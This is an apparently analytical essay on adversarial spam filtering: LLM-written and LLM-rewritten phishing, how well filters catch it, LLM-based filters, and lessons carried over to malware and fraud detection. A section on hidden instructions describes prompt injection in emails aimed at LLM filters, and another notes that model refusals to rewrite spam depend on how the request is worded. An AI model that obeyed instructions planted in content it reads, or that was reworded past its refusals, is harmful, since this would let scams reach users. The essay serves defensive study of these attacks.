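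Barracuda's filters caught all of these emails. Suppose they catch 99.9% of human-written spam and 99% of machine-written spam. If 51% of the detected spam is machine-written, so is about 51% of all spam, but 91% of the spam that escapes is machine-written. If the two catch rates are swapped, that last figure is 9%. The sample is therefore a good guide to what spammers send to Barracuda's customers but almost no guide to what gets through. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao as saying that the better writing makes spam harder to detect, which may be true but can't be established from these data.

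Newer figures are higher and harder to interpret. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) takes the claim in its title from the security company Kaseya. The survey *SoK: Large Language Model-Generated Textual Phishing Campaigns* (2025) cites another company, KnowBe4, for the claim that 82% of phishing emails incorporate language models. "Incorporate" could mean anything from writing the whole message to correcting its spelling, and both companies sell protection against such mail.

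Language models make text easy to produce, but they haven't obviously multiplied the number of attacks. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, counted 425,808 phishing websites in June 2026. That was the highest monthly total since April 2023, when the count was 597,789. The totals depend on what people report, and APWG says some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it. Still, if writing the messages had been what held phishers back, one would expect a clearer rise.

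### Machine authorship as a sign of spam

If half of all spam is machine-written, a filter might treat machine-written text as evidence of spam. The strength of that evidence depends on how much ham is also machine-written, so it weakens as ordinary people and businesses use the same tools. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a sample of English-language webpages as of July 2026. If the figure for ham were also 10%, machine authorship would have a naive Bayes weight of log (0.51 / 0.10), or +1.6, somewhat more than the word "order" in the pills message. If 40% of ham were machine-written, the weight would be only +0.2.

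It is also getting harder to detect. Wescott, in *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, cites a theoretical result about the total variation distance between human and machine text. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a person's text falls in the set and the chance that a machine's does. If the distance is d, then for any detector

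t − f ≤ d

With d at 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text can catch at most 31% of machine text. As models write more like people, d shrinks, and so does the largest possible gap between the detector's true positive rate, t, and its false positive rate, f. The prevalence formula divides by t − f, so future estimates of machine-written spam will also be less reliable.

Wescott, who writes for the email security company Sublime, finds the signals useful for now. Some spammers paste a model's output into an email and leave its comments in the code. One storage scam contained the hidden comment "Styles removed as requested". Such slips can support other evidence, but Wescott expects any one of them to disappear within weeks or months. A spammer can also ask the model to leave out the comments.

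### Does rewriting get spam past a filter?

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tried something very close to Lowd and Meek's suggestion. They found good words by attacking a support vector machine, made sentences out of them, and inserted the words or sentences at various points in spam. They concluded that filters built on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, were both vulnerable. However, the filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message. If an innocent passage of that length comes first, the filter processes none of the advertisement and can reasonably classify the message as legitimate.

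Rewriting the whole message is a stronger attack because it removes suspicious words as well as adding innocent ones. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails from a public archive, first from instructions alone and then with three examples to imitate. The table shows how many of the 600 each filter missed.

| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
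|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Gmail missed 2% of the originals and almost 20% of the versions written with examples. On a separate set of 400 longer scams, mostly offers of large sums of money, its misses rose from 4 to about 50 with either method.

The instructions told the model to reword the message, to drop urgency, deadlines and sums of money, and to greet the recipient by name. In one example, a threat to block an account within 24 hours became a polite notice that an upgrade was available. In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, this change may greatly reduce the spammer's payoff, because fewer people may act on a notice that can wait. Afane and colleagues expected the calmer version to fool more people, but didn't test it on anyone. The machine-written messages in Barracuda's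 data were still urgent, which suggests that real spammers think they need urgency.

A test at Teesside University in England produced far worse results for Gmail and Outlook. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* reports on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of the researchers' legitimate machine-written emails as spam, while Outlook delivered all of those. Neither Yahoo nor Outlook did much to separate the phishing from the legitimate emails.

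Gmail missed at most a fifth of the rewritten phishing emails in one test and 86% of the machine-written ones in the other, although closely related models wrote both sets. The wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of it probably comes from differences in how the researchers sent the emails and what the emails contained besides the words.

### What a rewriting test measures

The sending account matters because a provider judges the sender along with the text. In Afane and colleagues' test, Gmail put 27 of 600 legitimate emails in the spam folder. No large provider could send 4.5% of its users' wanted mail to spam for long, so something about the test mail must have looked unusual. Perhaps old newsletters and discussion posts were arriving from accounts that had no reason to send them. A spammer with a hijacked account would start with a better reputation than a researcher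 with a new account.

Sending sixty-three messages to a few test inboxes produces no user complaints and no sudden burst of traffic. A real campaign of a million messages produces both, and the filter can start to block it within minutes. A small test therefore makes evasion look easier than it is for a bulk advertiser, though it is a fair imitation of a fraudster who writes to one company's accountant.

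Tests that leave out links omit important evidence that a filter can use. Suppose a spammer has a model rewrite "Cheap pills, order today" as "Your repeat prescription may cost less with us", and the filter also gives a weight to the link to the shop. The weights in this example are invented, and the threshold is 2.2, as before.

| Message | Words | Link | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with a known bad link | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | Spam |
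| Rewritten with the same link | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Spam |
| Rewritten with a new link | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | Ham, until the link gets a bad score |
| Rewritten with no link | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | Ham |

A tester who leaves out the link would find that rewriting beats the filter, but a spammer selling pills has to include one. Better wording also can't make a forged message pass an authentication check. Some test collections now include links and sender information. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) presents 23,100 generated variants of real emails, along with links, senders and attachments, so that a tester can compare a filter's classifications with and without them.

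Some fraudsters don't need a link. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026. The sender asked only for a click in 73% of them, and only for something else, such as a phone call or a reply, in 18%. Among fake invoices, the share that directed the victim to a phone number or messaging service rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Rewriting should be most useful for messages like these, because the filter has less to judge apart from the text and the sender.

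The age of the filter and of the test mail can distort the result further. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite spam that was almost 20 years old and sent it through SpamAssassin with its default settings. Their headline result, that 73.7% of the rewritten spam got through, refers to 101 of 137 messages from which they had removed most of the headers. Without those headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before it was rewritten, and the experiment continued only with the messages it caught. With the original headers in place, 9.4% of the rewritten spam got through. Replacing individual suspicious words, which they tried for comparison, never got more than 0.4% through.

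So rewriting did help, much more than swapping words did. But the paper doesn't mention training the filter's Bayesian part, and the test may mostly have measured handwritten rules. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) complain of the opposite exaggeration in research on phishing detectors, where paper after paper reports near-perfect accuracy while malicious email remains an unsolved problem. In both cases, a score on old, public mail is little evidence of how a filter performs in use.

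### Retraining on rewritten mail

Afane and colleagues also trained three simple classifiers on phishing emails that language models had rewritten. Their accuracy on rewritten emails improved by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the best, a support vector machine, reached 94.4%. Lowd and Meek found the same remedy for good words, and it has the same limitation. The test emails were rewritten in much the same way as the training emails, whereas a spammer can change the model's instructions at any time.

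Filters may not always need special training to catch machine-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector, trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail, that got an F1 score of 91% on 333 machine-written phishing emails aimed at particular people. (F1 combines precision with the share of phishing caught.) The detector presumably worked because the scams were still familiar, even though a machine had written the text.

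Rewriting spam with a language model cost Josten and Weis 0.17 cents per message. At that price, a spammer could easily afford a thousand versions of an advertisement, which would cost $1.70. A different version for each of 100 million recipients would cost $170,000, far more than the pill seller in the earlier example could earn. Bulk spammers are therefore likely to reuse each version many times, which gives the filter copies to learn from. Cheaper models will weaken this protection by making reuse less necessary.

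Some models also refuse such requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 20% to 25% of Josten and Weis's requests, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Yet GPT-4o rewrote the emails that Afane and colleagues used to test the filters, so refusals evidently depend heavily on the wording of the request.

### Does machine-written text persuade people?

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested personalized phishing emails on 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address, collected the personal information they found, and had a language model write an email tailored to that person. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing.

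The personalized emails had about the same advantage whether people or language models had written the generic ones. So the emails seem to have been persuasive because of the personal details, and machine authorship by itself seems to have made little difference. Fraudsters once had to tailor each message by hand, but with a language model they can do it for thousands of people with little effort.

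People who click a link can still become suspicious on the next page and not enter their password. The experiment also tested people rather than filters, but its method might help spam get past filters too. A model that writes about the recipient's own work will incidentally use many of the personal good words that Graham thought spammers could never know.

### Filters that are language models

Language models can also detect spam. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Basta and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 10,000 text messages, half of them spam. The models in the first four rows of the table had only a description of the task. The model in the last row was fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further on labelled messages.

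| Model | Ham blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20% | 14.31% |
| DeepSeek | 0.80% | 15.42% |
| Mixtral | 16.82% | 8.05% |
| Llama 2, largest version | 52.56% | 1.64% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Before fine-tuning, the models differed widely in what they classified as spam, and Llama 2 blocked more than half of the legitimate messages. Fine-tuning corrected this, and the researchers rated the result "good", meaning that both error rates were below 3%. That is a lenient standard for email. The TREC tests compared filters when each blocked 0.1% of legitimate messages, and at that level the better ones missed only a few percent of spam.

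All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones do better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. The models tested did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its sender intended. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort phishing emails by theme, and it agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (an F1 score of 98.8%). But all of those emails were phishing, so the result doesn't show how often the model would mistake legitimate email for phishing.

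Rewriting a spam message also helps it get past a language model. On Afane and colleagues' set of 400 money scams, GPT-4 missed 1 of the originals and 35 of the versions rewritten with examples. Gmail missed 4 of the originals and 51 of the rewritten versions, so understanding the text gave GPT-4 only a small advantage.

Misspellings are a smaller problem. Salman and colleagues changed one character in each common spam word in 300 messages, and in other tests inserted invisible characters or look-alike letters. Most models handled these changes well, and fine-tuning helped. A model trained on a lot of careless writing can probably recognize "p1lls" from the words around it. Fine-tuned models also lost much less accuracy than older classifiers when the researchers trained them on old spam and tested them on new spam.

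A filter built on a language model still has to delete invisible text before giving an email to the model, as Park and colleagues did. They show a button that appeared to read "Download SSA Document" (SSA is the US Social Security Administration), although the sender had put the invisible number 33191 between the visible characters.

Cost is the main obstacle to filtering mail with a language model. Google's earlier figure for the bad mail it stopped works out to 14.4 billion messages a day. Assuming a hundredth of a cent per message, reading those with a language model would cost $1.44 million a day, and reading legitimate mail would add to that. The provider has to pay to read every copy of an advertisement that the spammer paid to rewrite only once.

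Providers can avoid most of this expense by using the large model to help train a small one. The internet company Cloudflare describes using language models to search for new wordings of malicious sales emails, then training a small specialised model on the results to filter the mail. Cloudflare says this lets it adapt without waiting for large numbers of users to report missed messages. The small model can still miss wordings that the large one hasn't yet found.

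### Instructions hidden in mail

A language model used as a spam filter may also follow instructions in the email it is checking. Earlier filters didn't have this weakness. In a Bayesian filter, for example, a word can only raise or lower a score. A language model receives both its task description and the email as text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow only the task description. A sender can therefore add sentences telling the filter to treat the message as legitimate, a technique called prompt injection, and use the old tricks for hiding text to conceal them from the recipient.

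*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists such instructions among the attacks on these filters, along with rephrasing, misleading context and mixing languages. It assumes a filter with no outside check on the sender's identity. A large provider, however, can check authentication and reputation separately, and the text of the message can't affect those checks.

Park and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to treat each email only as evidence and to ignore any commands in it. This precaution is sensible, but the instruction is itself just more text for the model to process. Their accuracy tests used ordinary phishing emails, and probably few of the senders were trying to manipulate a language model, so the tests don't show how well the instruction works against senders who are.

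A safer defense is to limit what a successful instruction can achieve. The provider can remove invisible text before the model reads the message, accept only a score from the model, and never deliver a message based on that score alone. Legitimate mail seldom contains orders to a spam filter, so other parts of the system can also learn to treat such orders as strong evidence of spam, as Graham's filter did with "V1agra". People who write to each other about spam filters would be an exception, and their mail has always been at risk of being mistaken for spam.

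The damage can be greater when the model is an agent that acts on a user's mail, such as by answering it or opening links. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) argues that the standing instructions an operator gives an agent strongly affect how safe it is. The experiments used 11 models and phishing links on trusted services such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages. In 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, the links led to the sender's own domain, so an operator could do very well on this test by telling the agent to distrust any message whose links lead elsewhere. In a real inbox, that rule would flag many newsletters, and a phisher could satisfy it by buying one domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link.

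## What carried over to malware, fraud and abuse detection

Antivirus programs, card-fraud detectors and the systems that remove fake accounts from social networks also face opponents who change their behaviour to avoid detection. The history of spam filtering suggests five claims about such systems, any of which could be false outside email.

- Adding innocent content defeats a detector that adds up evidence. Malware might be different, because a program has to keep working after somebody alters it.
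- Attackers will corrupt whatever a detector learns from. They might not bother if evading it is easier.
- A test overstates a detector's accuracy unless it trains the detector on older examples and tries it on newer ones. This wouldn't matter in a field where attacks hardly change.
- Retraining quickly matters more than having a clever model. A model that went on recognising new attacks for years would refute this.
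- Features that cost attackers more to change stay useful for longer. Attackers might find a cheap way around them.

### Malware padded with a video game

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product, relied mainly on a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 two researchers at the Sydney company Skylight Cyber got known malware past it by copying text strings from an online game and adding them to the end of the malicious files.

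Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how the researchers found the weakness. They bought a copy of the product and reverse-engineered it. The software examined about 4 million features of each file, and they feared that finding the important ones would take months. Then they noticed that Cylance had whitelisted certain families of programs to avoid blocking legitimate software, and they guessed that anything resembling those programs would get a good score.

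The product scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. Adding the game's strings raised the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, from −1,000 to 545, and that of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −799 to 998. The product also failed to stop the altered malware when the researchers ran it.

The researchers tried the same strings on another 384 malicious files. About 84% got through according to Vice, and almost 90% according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game*. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports about 85%, but adds that the method worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests.

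BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that this was not a "universal bypass" but a way around one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The bypass wasn't universal, since some files were still caught, but a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can alter a file and try again. The company fixed the scoring on its own servers within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still manipulate enough of the remaining features to evade detection, though it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder.

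Padding therefore worked outside mail too, and it had fewer drawbacks for the attacker there. A person who opens a padded advertisement sees the padding, but strings added to the end of a program file don't change how the program runs, so the need to keep malware working did not protect Cylance. The product also wrote its exact scores to a log file, feedback of the kind Gmail refused to give spammers.

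The claim about adding up evidence is too narrow, because a neural network can also learn that a game's strings mean little in a file that encrypts the user's documents. Cylance's network apparently hadn't learned this, probably because whitelisted programs got special treatment. Spam filters have the same problem when their builders try hard not to block ham. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, thought the bias would be difficult to remove without blocking games again. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected a quick fix, but conceded it was possible that "we overestimated the goodness" of some features.

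One product is not much of a sample. The researchers didn't test Cylance's rivals, which relied less on machine learning.

### Doctored files in the antivirus industry

Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them, often through VirusTotal, a Google service that runs each file through many companies' products. This helps them respond to new malware, but it can also lead one company to rely on another's wrong verdict.

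Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, demonstrated the danger in 2010 by flagging harmless files as malicious and sending them to VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. News reports mention 10 files and the company mentions 20, but both could be right if it flagged only half of the files. Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had run a similar test, sending two slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and telling it that they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all the products did.

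Somebody then used this weakness to make Microsoft's antivirus software quarantine a piece of printer code on many customers' computers in March 2013. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a republished Reuters story, quotes Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's anti-malware research. He found that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file. Microsoft's software had classified the copy as malicious and then quarantined the original because the two looked similar. His team later found thousands of other good files altered in the same way. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG received about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, ending in early 2013.

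The method closely resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes. The doctored copy was correctly labeled malicious, but the same label was also applied to the harmless code, which caused the damage.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of carrying out such attacks on rivals for more than ten years, some of them on the orders of its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false. It said that the 2010 files were a single, publicly announced experiment, and that it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party's uploads caused false alarms. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said they "may not be legitimate".

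The public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer file. Sharov, a competitor with little reason to defend the company, doubted the story. In a tweet quoted by The Register (2015), the security researcher Liam O'Murchu said he had investigated the attacks and had suspects, but Kaspersky wasn't one of them. Several companies independently reported finding the doctored files, so their existence is not in dispute.

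This supports the claim about training data, with two reservations. It is unclear from the reports how much of the affected software learned statistically and how much matched files against signatures, so the attack may have exploited automatic copying more than machine learning. The claim that "whatever feeds training will be attacked" is also too strong, even for mail, where nobody seems to have documented a dictionary attack by real spammers. Attackers corrupt feedback when it is easy or the target is valuable. Ratings are easy to corrupt. For example, the 4chan users who gave CNN's app thousands of one-star reviews needed only accounts.

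### Android malware and the order of time

As early as 1998, mail researchers had tested a filter on messages newer than those it was trained on. Nearly twenty years later, prominent papers on Android malware were still mixing old and new apps in their training and test sets. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the results, using two well-known detectors and 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. One detector, Drebin, is a linear support vector machine that classifies apps by traits such as the permissions they request. The other, MaMaDroid, classifies them by how their functions call one another.

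They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision with recall (here, the share of malware flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

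Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling the samples before splitting them into training and test data puts a few members of almost every family into the training data, so the detector is rarely tested on a new family. If the malware and legitimate apps come from different periods, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from legitimate apps, for example by checking for functions that Android added only recently.

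The share of malware in the test also affects the F1 score. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malware, it would flag 90 malicious apps and 45 legitimate ones, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 of the 1,000 were malware, the same detector would get 0.94. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

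MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, but it did worst in the realistic test. The best in that test was a deep neural network using Drebin's features, which averaged 0.64 over the two years. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, followed 259,230 apps for four years after training. Over that longer period the neural network lost its advantage, averaging 0.49 against Drebin's 0.50. The extended study also found milder changes in Windows programs and PDF files. Part of the apparent decline for Windows arose because the people who assembled that collection had deliberately included more elusive malware in 2018.

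Evaluations need to respect time order, but that isn't enough. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections of apps from 2014 to 2018 that both followed the original study's rules. Drebin averaged 0.86 on one and 0.70 on the other, and four other detectors showed similar gaps.

One cause was where the apps came from. In the easier collection, the legitimate apps came from Google Play and most of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. To test the effect of origin, the researchers trained Drebin on legitimate apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. It scored 0.90 on test apps with the same origins but only 0.08 when they swapped the origins in the test, because it had mostly learned to recognise the app store. A spam filter can make the same mistake when Enron's ham is mixed with spam from elsewhere, so Cormack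 and Lynam searched for clues that revealed which spam had been added.

The way apps are dated can also distort results. Both collections ordered apps by roughly when they were built, but an app may not appear in an app store until much later. When Chow and colleagues reordered one collection by when the apps became available, the performance of all five detectors declined faster. The detectors' ranking also depended on the years chosen. On the harder collection, Drebin beat the neural network when both trained on data from 2016 but lost badly when both trained on data from 2017. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several starting years and reporting the average and the spread.

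Researchers have been slow to adopt even the original rules. *Impact of "TESSERACT"* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) counted 415 citations of the study by September 2024, but only 27 papers that had corrected both the time order and the share of malware. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, January 2026) still found discrepancies between collections that satisfied both requirements. New test collections do at least build in time order. *McNdroid* (2026) provides 858,859 samples, divided so that detectors train on past apps and are tested on later ones.

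### Retraining or a better model?

Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much retraining helped. Each month they took the apps the detector had classified with the least confidence and retrained it with the correct labels for those apps. Sculley and Wachman's spam filter had chosen messages to label in much the same way. The table shows the average F1 over two years.

| New apps labelled | Labels needed | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
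|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

With 709 labels, Drebin overtook the neural network that was never retrained, which scored 0.64. That favours retraining over using a more sophisticated model. But the last column suggests that retraining can't make up for poorly chosen features, since MaMaDroid did worse with all 71,988 labels than Drebin did with 709.

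Newer results mostly support retraining. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on Windows programs. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate files. Its F1 averaged 66% without retraining and 91% with monthly retraining on every new file. Labelling only the 10% of files the model was least sure about gave 90%. On Android apps, replacing a support vector machine with a random forest changed the score by about two points when neither was retrained, while retraining added five to eight points.

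The labels for retraining, however, have to come from outside the detector. When Minnei and colleagues let the Windows detector label new files itself and learn from the ones it was most confident about, its F1 fell to 61% or lower, worse than with no retraining. Its mistakes became training examples, much as unreported spam can train a mail filter to accept similar messages.

Frequent retraining sometimes adds little accuracy. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) describes a method that retrains only when it detects a change in the malware. This required about 40% fewer models than retraining at every interval, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

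Two papers from 2026 report detectors that might need no retraining. *Moirae* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to examine apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while that of an older detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) makes a similar claim for another group of agents. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence against the claim about retraining.

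The test apps are old, so an AI model's training data may include text written after 2021 that describes the malware it is tested on. The model would then have information that was not available when the malware appeared. A convincing test would use malware that appeared after the agents' models had finished training. The papers also report different 2021 accuracy figures for CL-Malware, 71% in MARD's test and 62% in Moirae's.

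### Features that attackers have to pay for

*Moirae* also bears on whether features that are hard for attackers to change remain useful for detection. It runs an app and records its behaviour. An attacker can easily add a few strings to an app that steals passwords, but can't remove the theft without defeating the app's purpose. Yet by 2021 *Moirae* was catching only about 77% of malware, partly because some malicious behaviour starts only under conditions that its tests didn't trigger. An attacker can therefore keep the malicious behaviour and avoid detection by delaying it until after the test.

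Minnei and colleagues directly measured how long features stay useful. They checked whether each feature that indicated malware or legitimate software in the training data still indicated the same class in the next batch. Their stability score is the share of features that kept their direction minus the share that changed. It correlated with the detector's F1 at 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. The score helps explain why a detector has declined, but it requires labels for the new batch, so it identifies lasting features only afterwards. It also doesn't measure how hard those features are to change. A feature can also last because attackers haven't noticed it, as Hearn said of Gmail's undisclosed features.

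The idea was familiar to people fighting abuse on social networks. In 2011 Facebook's engineers described the Facebook Immune System, which checked actions on the site in real time. Drawing on their experience of running the system rather than on measurements, they advised responding fast and targeting the features that were hardest for attackers to change.

As Gmail's defences raised the price of new accounts, some spammers began hijacking existing ones. An account's history was easier to steal than to build. In card fraud, similarly, a thief who buys a card number also gets the owner's long record of honest payments. But the thief doesn't automatically get the owner's phone, location or shopping habits, so a card issuer that checks these makes the thief imitate several things at once. Google's login checks did much the same to Gmail hijackers.

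It is therefore more accurate to say that a feature lasts as long as it is hard both to change and to borrow. Of the five claims, this one has the least direct evidence outside mail.

### Where mail is a poor guide

Mail users label spam for free, and almost anyone can tell a pill advertisement from a letter, but labeling malware takes experts. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels in their experiment would take nine days, the 7,189 labels 90 days, and the full 71,988 about 900 days, longer than the two years the experiment covered.

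Most researchers label malware using antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal, which take about a year to settle. Partly for that reason, Pendlebury and colleagues used no apps from after 2016. Their retraining experiment gave the detector each month's labels in their final form, which no company could have had at the time. Quick retraining probably helps less in practice, because the newest malware has the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues also left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged. These made up about 13% of the archive they drew on and are presumably among the hardest to classify.

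Fraud labels come late for a different reason. A card issuer may not learn about a fraudulent payment until the cardholder reads a statement. If the issuer declines a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. A spam folder, by contrast, keeps the blocked message, so the recipient can correct the filter if it was wrong.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. Anyone who bought CylancePROTECT could study it for as long as they liked, while a spammer can only send test messages to Gmail, whose filter runs on Google's computers. Hearn had objected to moving Gmail's filter onto users' devices because spammers could then study it the same way, and the Cylance case suggests he was right to worry.

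Wrong decisions also differ in how much harm they do. A misfiled email can usually wait, and a customer whose card is declined may have another one, but quarantining a printer driver can stop printing for thousands of people at once. The right value of λ, the number of missed attacks that are as bad as one wrong block, therefore depends on what the system blocks and how easily somebody can undo the block. Minnei and colleagues compare malware detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate used to compare spam filters in the TREC trials. On a computer with 10,000 legitimate program files, that rate would mean 100 false alarms. That risk makes Cylance's whitelist seem less foolish, even though it let malware in.

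### Did anybody predict this?

A sceptic could object that these claims are hindsight, and loose enough to fit whatever happened. The dates answer part of the objection.

| Claim | Already in print for mail | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent padding | Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Cylance, 2019 |
| Corrupted training data | Nelson and colleagues, 2008 | Microsoft's printer file, 2013 |
| Tests in order of time | Sahami and colleagues, 1998 | Android malware tests, 2018 |
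| Frequent retraining | Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Android malware tests, 2018 |
| Costly changes | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Facebook, 2011 |

The Berkeley group also meant its work to apply beyond mail. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 classification of attacks covers learning systems in general and uses spam as its running example. In it, a contractor poisons a filter to block a rival's bid, with much the same motive that Reuters' sources attributed to Kaspersky. In 2018, a year before the Cylance attack, Biggio and Roli's history treated evasion and poisoning as problems for machine learning as a whole. Ashkenazy called the Cylance bypass a "world-first" against a security company's machine learning, but Vice also quotes Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, who wasn't surprised that making malware look like benign files had worked.

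The order of events is less clear for poisoning. If the former Kaspersky employees told the truth, poisoning attacks on antivirus companies began by about 2005, before the Berkeley experiments. Card-fraud detectors had been judging accounts by their behaviour since the early 1990s, so mail providers may have learned the value of behavioural features from banks or rediscovered it themselves.

Selection bias is a more serious problem than hindsight. The Cylance attack became news because the padding worked, and a researcher who fails to fool an antivirus product has little to publish. The Android studies are stronger evidence because they tested several detectors under fixed rules and reported results both for and against the claim about retraining. MaMaDroid stayed behind however much it was retrained, which contradicts the strong form of that claim and shows that it is falsifiable.
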